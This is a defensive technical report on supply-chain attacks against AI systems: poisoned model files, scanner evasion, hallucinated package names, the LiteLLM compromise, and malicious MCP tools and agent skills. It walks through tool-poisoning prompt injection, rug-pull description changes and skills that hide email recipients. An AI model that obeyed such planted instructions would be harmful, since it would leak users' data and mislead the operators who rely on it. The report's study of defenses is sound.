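The weights themselves can still be harmful. Converting the poisoned adapter described earlier to safetensors would remove any code hidden in the file but leave the backdoor in place. The provider therefore still has to test the model and find out where it came from.

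Many repositories keep the old pickle file after adding a safetensors version. The invented provider should make its loader refuse pickle files, because a loader that falls back to pickle when the safetensors file is missing would let an attacker choose the less secure format.

### The flaws in PyTorch's restricted mode

PyTorch, the most widely used software framework for developing AI models, has a "weights only" mode as a compromise for people who need pickle files. In this mode, a file can call only functions on a short approved list.

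OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that let a model file run an attacker's commands even in this mode. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier versions, received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and was fixed in version 2.6.0. The original report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe. Developers who had turned it on for protection were exposed.

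In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) reported another flaw in the same mode. A malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code with the permissions of the program that loaded it. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. In July, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, presented another attack that bypassed the mode. They believed it was the first to do so, but the April 2025 flaw had already made this possible.

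The restricted mode is still much safer than unrestricted loading, but some models do not work with it. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that needed a function outside the approved list. Some software libraries solve this by turning the mode off for their users. A provider may therefore be loading files without restrictions even though PyTorch now restricts loading by default.

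Kellas and colleagues propose deriving a list of permitted functions for each library from its source code. Their tool blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but also rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones. An attacker who had studied the tool might still get past it.

### Malicious models on public hubs and what scanners miss

Estimates of how many public models are malicious vary widely. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that found 91 malicious models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, about one in 8,000. Pradhan and colleagues cite another study that found 14 among 12,793, about one in 900. The studies used different detection tools and selections of models, and both could count only the malicious models that their tools recognised.

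Even the higher rate is low, but providers do not choose models at random. An attacker who copies the name and description of a popular speech recogniser needs only one upload to reach people looking for the original.

Hubs scan for malicious files. Most scanners read a file's instructions without running them, and check the functions it calls against a list of dangerous ones. Such a list can't be complete, because a harmless-looking function in one of Python's many libraries may call a dangerous one.

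In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) identified 22 ways five common AI frameworks could load a pickle file, and 19 of them escaped all four scanners tested. They also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. Pradhan and colleagues later tested ten scanners, and the strongest of their three attacks went undetected 63% of the time.

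These figures show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a pickle file is safe. They do not measure what share of existing malware gets through, because both groups designed their files to avoid detection.

### Code and configuration files in model repositories

Choosing safetensors does not help if the repository also contains code that runs when the model loads. Such code is often there for a good reason, because a model with a new design may need code that specifies how its weights work together, while a standard model needs only its weights and a few settings.

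A user allows a repository's custom code to run by setting an option such as "trust_remote_code" to true. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), the software then downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the same permissions as any other Python program that user starts. The study covered around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs.

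They describe three ways to exploit the option. An attacker can publish a modified copy of a genuine model as an improved version, take over a trusted developer's account, or replace files as the user downloads them. In the last case, the attacker can also tamper with the copy stored on the user's computer, so later loads run malicious code even though the original repository is clean.

If an attacker takes over a trusted account, the developer's good reputation increases the risk, because users are more willing to allow code from a developer they know. Reviewing the code once is also not enough if the system always fetches the newest version, because the provider's permission would then cover code written after the review.

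Configuration files usually contain only settings, but a setting can make the loader read a local file, contact a website or fetch another repository. In the invented system, each adapter's configuration file might name the speech recogniser that the adapter belongs to. An attacker who changed that name could make the system load a different recogniser, possibly with its own code. The provider therefore has to check the configuration file as well as the weights.

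Ding and colleagues searched 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for suspicious settings. Their rules flagged 13,091 repositories for settings that involved files, 1,324 for websites and 35,761 for other repositories. They then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with a language model and by hand, and considered only two malicious. Many of the 998 false alarms probably had an innocent explanation, such as an adapted model whose settings still named the model it came from.

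Even the two remaining cases are uncertain. Their configuration files pointed to unknown repositories, which is risky, but Ding and colleagues do not report that either harmed anyone. One belonged to an account called "HuggingWorm" and may have been a demonstration. The study is good evidence that simple rules produce too many alarms for people to review, but weak evidence of how common real attacks through configuration files are.

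### Package names invented by language models

AI agents that write software often install packages during a task. Suppose the invented provider asks a coding agent to repair the map tool, and the agent decides it needs a package for converting coordinates. Installing the package can run code with the agent's permissions before the repaired tool has started.

The agent may also request a package that does not exist, because language models sometimes generate plausible but false package names. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker can prompt a model with many programming questions, collect the false names, and register one of them with malicious code. Anyone who later follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's package. The attack takes little effort because PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, let anyone with an email address upload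 a package and do not review first-time uploads.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues carried out the first large study of package hallucination, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), published at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 language models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, then compared the packages the models named with registry lists. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight open models, including some very small ones.

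| Study | Models | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 3 commercial models from 2023–2024 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models from 2023–2024 | 21.7% |
| Churilov | 5 models from October 2025 to March 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* | 8 open models, Python only | 24.7% |

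Spracklen and colleagues counted 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% were invented, including 205,474 different names. That percentage is not the share of installations that would fail, because only 7% of the models' answers contained an installation command. The researchers obtained the other names by asking the models which packages were needed.

Many of the invented package names were predictable, so an attacker can register the ones that recur. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 questions that had each produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions and 39% never came back.

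The newer models in Churilov's study generated nonexistent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024. One of them, DeepSeek V3.2, was an open model, so the large gap between commercial and open models has closed among the strongest models, although small open models still generate many such names. All five models generated the same 104 nonexistent names, so one malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products.

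Churilov also found that 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 different invented names were registered within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others. The models also generated at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. The danger is therefore real, but these results do not suggest that attackers are registering invented names on a large scale.

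Checking that a package exists before installing it stops an agent from requesting an unregistered name, but the check succeeds once an attacker has registered that name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, give some idea of how often this check would be too weak. They tested models that run on a user's own computer, and half of the suspicious names they found already belonged to packages on PyPI, mostly low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A classifier had flagged these packages from their names and registry information, so they were not necessarily malicious.

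Letting the model look up package information before it answers helps more, reducing the invented share from 24.7% to 11.5% in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Churilov did not test agents with such access, which may invent far fewer names than the table suggests. But a lookup can return an attacker's package, so an agent still needs some basis for trusting what it finds.

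### Automatic updates and the LiteLLM compromise

A genuine, popular and well-maintained package can suddenly become dangerous. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source package that lets a program use language models from many companies through a single interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained how they believed this had happened (Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*):

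1. LiteLLM's automatic build process used Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying which version to fetch. It received a compromised one.
2. All steps of the build process shared one environment, so the scanner could read passwords and keys intended for other steps.
3. These included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, which the attackers stole.
4. The attackers used them to publish their own versions.

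The attackers did not need to change LiteLLM's public source code, and its maintainers found no malicious code there. A customer who carefully reviewed that code would have found nothing wrong.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched for cloud access keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a server outside LiteLLM's control. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* explains that the second version added a file that Python processes every time it starts. The malicious code therefore ran whenever any Python program started in that installation, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

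LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and PyPI puts the normal rate at about 1,700.

PyPI compared the malicious downloads with the normal rate and estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. The first user warning came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so operators whose systems updated before then had no report to act on. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM themselves, because other packages, including frameworks for AI agents, install it as a component.

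The incident did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image. This image bundled the program with everything it needed to run, and the version of each component was specified in advance.

Going back to an earlier version does not undo such an attack. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. If this happened to the invented system, its fallback could keep handling calls, but the provider would also have to replace every password and key that the compromised program could read.

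After the attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build process, began to pin its components to specific versions and planned a waiting period before adopting new ones. Even a one-day wait would have protected a customer from both malicious versions. But delaying every update also delays security fixes. A provider that had stayed on PyTorch 2.5.1 would have avoided any malicious later release, but its software would still have the flaw that let a model file execute an attacker's commands in the supposedly safe mode. PyPI therefore recommends combining a waiting period with a scan for known vulnerabilities, so that urgent security updates can be installed sooner.

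## Loading tools, plug-ins and skills into AI agents

Malicious model files and packages do harm by running code. A component loaded by an AI agent can also do harm without malicious code, because the agent's language model uses the component's description as guidance. A scanner that checks only for dangerous code won't detect such a component.

### What an agent loads

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as a map search. The model receives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input format listing the values the tool needs, but not the tool's code. It uses this information to determine when to call the tool and what to send.

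A skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in three stages. The agent reads the skill's name and short description when a session starts, reads the full instructions when a user's request matches the description, and runs code if the instructions call for it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the format as an open standard in October 2025 and that coding agents from OpenAI and Google also support it. Some products use the older word "plug-in" for add-ons like these.

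A skill is supposed to give the model instructions, unlike a tool's description, which is supposed to give it information. A filter that blocked all instructions would therefore block every skill. Someone has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's purpose, which is much harder to automate than blocking them all.

### One tool from discovery to call

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a shared set of rules for connecting agents to tools. In July 2026, the project reported almost half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent's software that communicates with the server.

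Suppose the invented emergency-call system uses an agent to locate callers. The agent reads the transcript, gets coordinates from the map tool and shows them to the dispatcher. The steps below follow the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

| Step | What happens | Text from the server that reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The client asks the server which tools it offers | Every tool's name, description and input format |
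| Selection | The model compares the transcript with the descriptions and picks the map tool | Nothing new |
| Call | The client sends the caller's description of the place to the server | Nothing new |
| Result | The server returns coordinates or an error | The whole answer, including any error message |
| Update | The server changes its list, and the client fetches it again | New or altered descriptions |

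Whoever runs the map server can therefore put text in front of the model before the agent first uses the tool, with each answer, and whenever the list changes. Error messages are an easily overlooked way to do this. The specification recommends passing a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its request. That helps when a date is in the wrong format, but a dishonest operator could return an error requesting the caller's medical details, and the agent might send them.

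### Instructions hidden in a description

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, and it works before anyone calls the tool. Suppose an emergency centre adds a weather tool to the invented system, and the tool's description contains an instruction to move every location one kilometre north before displaying it. The agent might apply this instruction to every result from the map tool, even if it never checks the weather, and an inspection of both tools' code would find nothing wrong.

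*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such attacks work. Its 1,348 test cases used 353 genuine tools from 45 MCP servers. Each case combined an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool, whose description told the agent to misuse a different, legitimate tool. The poisoned tool never ran, and an attack succeeded only if the agent made the harmful call to the legitimate one.

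Across 20 combinations of model and settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 5.1% for one version of Qwen3 to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Instructions that altered a tool call the user wanted, for example by changing an email's recipient, worked 46.7% of the time. Instructions to make an unrelated call worked less often, probably because the result looked less like what the user had asked for. Even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the agent ignored the instruction, not because it recognised an attack.

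Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Switching on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, in one case from 14.0% to 41.8%. Model size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

These are laboratory results for models from 2024 and 2025, so they are poor estimates for current agents. Each test ended when the model chose a tool call, before a permission check or a human could stop it. However, a determined attacker would adapt the descriptions to each model, which these tests did not do.

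### The gap between checking and use

An agent uses a component after a reviewer has approved it, so the review does not cover anything that changes in between.

The MCP specification lets a server change its list of tools. The server should notify clients that have asked to be told of changes, but a malicious server can omit the notice. A tool definition has no field for a version number or checksum, so a client has to keep its own copy and compare the two to detect changes. *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, a proposal for securing the protocol, calls a malicious change made after a tool has been approved a "rug pull".

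The server also suggests how long a client may reuse a saved list, and the example in the specification allows five minutes. A client that followed this example could fetch up to 288 lists a day, so a provider that reviewed the descriptions once a day would see only one of those lists.

The list of tools may also depend on the credentials in the request, which is reasonable because an ordinary user should not see an administrator's tools. But a server can then offer harmless tools to the provider's test account and different ones to a live emergency centre. If the server runs on someone else's computer, its code can also change while the description stays the same, so comparing descriptions will not detect the change.

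Skills have the same problem when a marketplace lists them without storing them. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined two such marketplaces, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, whose installers fetch files from the code-hosting site GitHub. If an author renames their GitHub account, somebody else can sometimes register the old name and put new files at the old address. The researchers found 121 exposed skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. They reserved the account names to keep attackers out and do not report that anyone had exploited the weakness.

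A change made without malicious intent can also do harm. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) warns that a partly broken skill may return wrong or incomplete results without an error, and that the agent may base later decisions on them. If the company that makes the invented system's map tool swapped the order of latitude and longitude, an ambulance could go to the wrong place.

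### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security discovered an MCP server that secretly copied its users' emails to an outsider. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) describes it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, appeared on the npm package registry and imitated Postmark, a service businesses use to send emails from their software.

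Postmark explains that the attacker built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. From then on, the attacker received a hidden copy of every email. The change took a single line of code, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*. A careful review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong.

ThaiCERT dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the attacker spent only about two days building trust with harmless versions. OSV published a malware record that scanners can use, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. A provider that relied on such records could have been exposed for nine days.

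It is unclear how many people lost emails. The Stack reports 1,500 downloads a week, and Paubox gives a total of 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm, but these figures include harmless versions and perhaps automated downloads.

The case was mainly an ordinary attack through malicious code, although it is often cited as evidence of the dangers of MCP. The server could add the hidden recipient after the agent had handed over a correct email, so the attacker did not need to deceive the model. MCP made the attack more damaging because users had given the server access to their outgoing emails, some of which contained password reset links.

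### Look-alike names

Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm, so a developer who searched there for the official version could find only an imitation.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does little to prevent such confusion. A tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that clients add a server identifier to the tool's name, but advises against using the server's own name as the identifier, because another server may have the same one. The documentation for MCP's official Python kit describes a server's identity as "self-reported and unverified" and unsuitable for security decisions.

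Agents that install their own components make the problem worse. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer, and ClawHub is its official skill marketplace. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a user can ask OpenClaw in ordinary language to install a skill. If the request is ambiguous, OpenClaw searches ClawHub and takes the top result. An attacker who can manipulate the ranking can therefore choose what some users install.

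### Permissions and combinations of tools

A skill's scripts run on the user's computer, normally with all the user's permissions, whereas an MCP server may run on someone else's computer. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, warns that an OpenClaw skill can put almost the whole computer at risk unless the user isolates the agent.

Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users think they are approving and what a skill can do. After a single approval, a skill may be able to read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. Researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this in December 2025, without attacking real users. Their skill supposedly made animated images but downloaded and ran ransomware.

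Checking which permissions a skill requests is not enough. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 632 weaknesses and attack techniques in 157 skills that they classed as malicious. Only four were requests for excessive permissions, and twelve were attempts to gain additional permissions. The attackers rarely had to request more permissions because the skills already ran with the user's.

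Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In March, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) drew attention to what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it out. The agent in the invented example would have all three if it could read past call records, process what callers say and send messages to hospitals.

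Reviewing tools one at a time cannot reveal this risk, which depends on everything the agent has loaded in the session. If the agent has already loaded ten tools, an eleventh creates ten new pairs to examine, as well as larger combinations.

### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

A vulnerable skill has a weakness that somebody could exploit, while a malicious skill was written to do harm. Surveys that count both produce much higher figures than surveys that count only skills confirmed as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026), which tested a new detection tool on seven registries, belongs to the second group, as does the work of Liu, Chen and colleagues.

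| Study | Skills examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Automatic scan | 26.1% had at least one vulnerability; 5.2% had a severe one |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Scan, then test runs in isolation, then review by two people | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Automatic scan, then review of 620 flagged skills | 400 malicious (0.27%) |
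| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 | Comparison of scanners, then a check of 2,887 flagged cases against the surrounding software project | Scanners flagged 3.8–41.9%; 15 of the 2,887 cases remained suspicious (0.52%) |

The 26.1% and 0.16% figures differ mostly because their definitions differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues counted careless practices, such as not specifying a required package's version, and acknowledge that their method cannot reliably distinguish these from malicious ones.

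The security company Snyk found flaws in 36.8% of 3,984 skills, but its *Technical Report* (2026) lists only 76, or 1.9%, as confirmed malicious. *SoK* (2026), an academic overview, confuses flawed skills with malicious ones when it refers to a "36.8% malicious-skill rate". Snyk's count of 76 is also incomplete, because its staff did not have time to review every flagged skill.

Even confirmed cases are open to dispute. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked the 157 skills and judged 95 malicious, 34 harmless and 28 risky or unclear. Liu, Chen and colleagues had treated the removal of all 157 from the marketplaces as independent confirmation, but a marketplace may also remove a doubtful skill as a precaution.

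The true number of malicious skills could be higher, because Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each of 4,287 suspicious skills for no more than 60 seconds at a time. In a sample of those they had not confirmed as malicious, 93.2% contained code or instructions that had not become active during the test. These skills were not necessarily harmful, but if a tenth of them were, the total would rise by more than 380.

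Holzbauer and colleagues provide the best evidence that scanners flag too many skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. Many of the flagged skills had an innocent explanation in the surrounding project. However, the paper's figure of 0.52% leaves out ClawHub and may miss malicious skills that a capable attacker has surrounded with a convincing project. Two reviewers checked 18 flagged projects by hand and found all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% of flagged projects could be malicious at the 95% confidence level.

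### What malicious skills contain

Liu, Chen and colleagues found 84.2% of the 632 weaknesses and techniques in the skills' written instructions and 8.5% in executable code. One email skill included instructions to add a hidden recipient to messages without telling the user. It achieved much the same result as postmark-mcp without any code. Another skill was a near-copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three lines added to the original 484. The added lines were instructions to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files.

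Guo and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found almost no prompt injection among 703 malicious skills from public registries. In 86.3% of the skills, the text claimed that the agent first had to install a trustworthy-looking program, which was malware. They classify this as imitation of a software dependency, not as prompt injection. Both studies are therefore consistent with attacks that usually start in the text but do most of their damage through ordinary malware that the agent downloads. Attacks that relied on instructions alone were a small minority in early 2026.

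Skills that manipulate the agent through text may also be harder to find than those with malicious code. The best specialised detector that Guo and colleagues tested caught 98.4% of the skills with malicious code but performed far worse on the text-based ones.

### The ClawHub campaign

On 1 February 2026, Koi Security disclosed a campaign it called ClawHavoc. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that Koi had reviewed all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious, about 12%. Koi linked 335 of them to ClawHavoc.

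Four days later, the security firm Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers chose names similar to those of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings to appear above the genuine ones. Their skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish on ClawHub, they needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

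The totals depend heavily on whether copies count separately. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues had collected, which left 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. Two accounts published 81% of the original 703. These numbers reflect a few busy attackers, so they are a poor guide to the risk from a typical skill author.

They also measure what attackers published, not what happened to users. Download counts cannot fill the gap, because the attackers had inflated them.

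### What the marketplaces and the protocol's designers changed

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub, though its developers called the scanning "not a silver bullet". The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub approves skills rated harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes. Daily scans shorten the time between checking and use for new installations, but they do not examine copies that users have already installed.

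Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later found malicious skills that had passed the checks. One file exceeded the size limits of two scanners. By November, according to Yang and colleagues, ClawHub was using detectors from NVIDIA and Tencent as well as its own rules. Skills.sh used three outside services, while SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files, had no scanner. Scanning does not guarantee that a skill is safe, since *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 malicious skills on three registries that already had security checks.

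More scanning also produces more warnings. NVIDIA's detector issued warnings against installing 45.8% of about 84,500 ClawHub skills. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best detector overall missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Many false alarms occurred because a detector flagged a sensitive action, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed it for its stated purpose.

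If 200 of 100,000 skills were malicious, a detector with the same error rates as the best detector would catch 186 of them but also flag almost 6,300 harmless skills. Only about 3% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have added labels, called annotations, that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. A client can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. During the design discussions, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it cannot trust. The designers decided to treat labels as hints, which clients must not trust unless they trust the server. As the MCP project acknowledges, a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to enforce it outside the protocol.

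The July 2026 version tightened the login procedures between clients and servers, which makes credentials harder to misuse but does not check whether a tool's description is accurate. The specification also says that a human "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. An earlier text, Model Context Protocol (2025), required explicit consent before every call but acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce this. Consent also has practical limits, because a dispatcher who must approve every map search during an emergency will soon do so without reading the request.

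## Controlling what may be loaded and what it can do

People soon stop reading requests for consent, so most of the protection has to come from checking components before they load and limiting what they can reach afterwards. Verifying a pickle file's signature after opening it, for example, is pointless because code in the file may already have run.

| Step | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
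| 1. Decide whether run-time loading is necessary | If the answer is no, every attack that depends on it | Malicious files already in the release |
| 2. List every component | Forgotten and unknown components | Harmful components on the list |
| 3. Allow only approved components | Look-alikes and invented package names | Mistakes in the approval |
| 4. Fix each component to one version by its hash | Silent replacement of a file | Flaws in that version; changes in a remote service |
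| 5. Verify the signature | Files from anyone without the publisher's key | Harmful files that the publisher signed; a stolen key |
| 6. Test the component | Known malware and measurable faults | Hidden triggers and untested combinations |
| 7. Run it in a sandbox with least privilege | Access to other files, networks and credentials | Misuse of the access it needs |
| 8. Log every load | Nothing directly, but it speeds up the investigation | Whatever the log leaves out |
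| 9. Return to the last good version if a check fails | Continued use of a bad component | Harm already done |

### Deciding what to load, and listing it

Pillar Security recommends disabling run-time loading or controlling it tightly. Disabling it is better if a component changes no more often than the system itself. The provider of the hypothetical emergency-call system needs to send out language adapters separately only if corrections to them cannot wait for the next system release.

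A software bill of materials is an inventory of everything in a product, including the components of its components. For a model, it should also record the base model, the file format and the origin of the training data. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models. After the LiteLLM compromise, an operator with an inventory could search it for the two malicious versions and find them even if another package had installed them.

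The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends an inventory of agents and tools with their versions, patch history and known security problems. Such an inventory cannot list what runs inside a third party's remote service. The guidance also advises organisations to scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers, since staff may have installed some without telling anyone.

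### Approval and renewed approval

An allowlist specifies what may load and blocks everything else. Approving exact files is safest, because approving a publisher also allows everything it releases later, and approving a folder allows any file that another program can write there.

A tool on a remote server has no file to approve, so the provider has to approve its description. The client can calculate a hash of the tool's name, description and input format, and compare it with the approved hash every time it fetches the list of tools. If the hashes differ, the client blocks the tool until a person has reviewed it.

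The NSA describes a demonstration involving the messaging service WhatsApp in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use.

Microsoft is letting its Copilot agents discover new and changed tools at run time, according to *NSA MCP Guidance*, a blog post by SkillSafe, a company that checks agent skills. Microsoft screens changed tools automatically, and administrators can restrict or disable the agents that use the feature. A changed tool still needs renewed approval after screening, because even a harmless new description can change when the model calls the tool, and the provider has not tested the new behaviour.

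Renewed approval does not help if the server's behaviour changes while its description stays the same. The provider of the invented system could avoid this by running its own fixed copy of the map server. Otherwise it could test the server every five minutes with 20 places whose coordinates are known, and block the tool after a wrong answer. This would quickly reveal swapped latitude and longitude, but not a server that gives false locations for only a few streets.

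### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 method. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different string. The provider records the hash of the file it tested, and the system refuses to load any file with a different hash.

A lockfile records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every software package, including those that other packages install. A coding agent trying to repair a failed build may regenerate the lockfile with newer versions, so it should not be able to change the lockfile without review.

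The system's original release cannot contain the hash of an adapter that the provider trains later, so the provider signs the new adapter's hash with a private key. The emergency centre's system verifies the signature with the matching public key, which came with the release. If a model consists of several files, the provider should sign a list of all their hashes so that an attacker cannot leave the weights intact and replace only the configuration file. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool works this way.

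A signature shows who published a component, not whether it is safe. If poisoned recordings entered the training data unnoticed, the provider would sign a poisoned adapter. Anyone who steals the private key can sign any component. But attackers who steal only the password for uploading files, as in the LiteLLM case, cannot produce a valid signature if the key is stored elsewhere.

Signatures on old versions also remain valid, so an attacker could offer the system an earlier version with a known flaw. To prevent this, the provider should sign a list of the versions it currently approves, and the system should refuse any list older than the one it has.

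### Scanners and safe loaders

If the invented provider uses only safetensors files for its own adapters, it needs scanners and safe loaders mainly for other developers' models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. That is far below the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025, but their study also included older repositories.

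Kellas and colleagues compared PyTorch's "weights only" mode with their own tool, PickleBall. Both are safe loaders, which allow only approved functions. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) used the same models to test several scanners and their own tool, ModelShield. ModelShield runs a model in an isolated process and monitors what it does to the computer.

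| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Safe loader with a list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| PyTorch's "weights only" mode | Safe loader with one fixed list | 84 | 95 |
| ModelAudit | Scanner | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Scanner | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and observes it | 47 | 0 |

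The safe loaders rejected every malicious model, but they also rejected many more harmless models than PickleScan or ModelScan did. At least one of the 84 models labelled "malicious" was harmless, which hardly affects the comparison. All 95 harmless models that PyTorch's mode rejected came from four of the 16 libraries, and it could not load any model from those four. PickleBall loaded 10 of the 14 models from one of them, the audio-processing library PyAnnote. A provider can therefore find out quickly whether a safe loader suits its library. Neither loader detects a backdoor in the weights.

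Of the 37 models that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of these only printed text. Missing them matters little in itself, but malware that waits for a certain date or until it is on an emergency centre's network would also do nothing harmful during the test.

Ali and Case then used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models that users had recently uploaded to three hubs, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of the 41, PickleScan 56% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison favours ModelShield, because the sample contains only models that it had detected. In a separate check of 10,000 models, the other scanners together flagged 565, of which eight were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of those eight.

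One of the 41 was disguised as a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file similar to the invented system's language adapters. While loading, it collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Another supposedly contained about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, so even a size check would have exposed it.

Scanners that consider how a file uses a function can avoid many false alarms. DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, traces a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and uses a language model to check whether the instructions fit normal loading. In their test, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. When they replaced the language model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. The provider should therefore also keep the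 version of its scanner, and of any model inside it, fixed.

A scanner's results can also depend on the setup. In Ali and Case's test, the scanner Fickling caught only two of the 84 malicious models, partly because it could not read PyTorch's archive format. Qin and colleagues reused almost all of those files, but in their test Fickling missed only 1.2% of the malicious models it could scan. It flagged nearly every harmless model in both studies.

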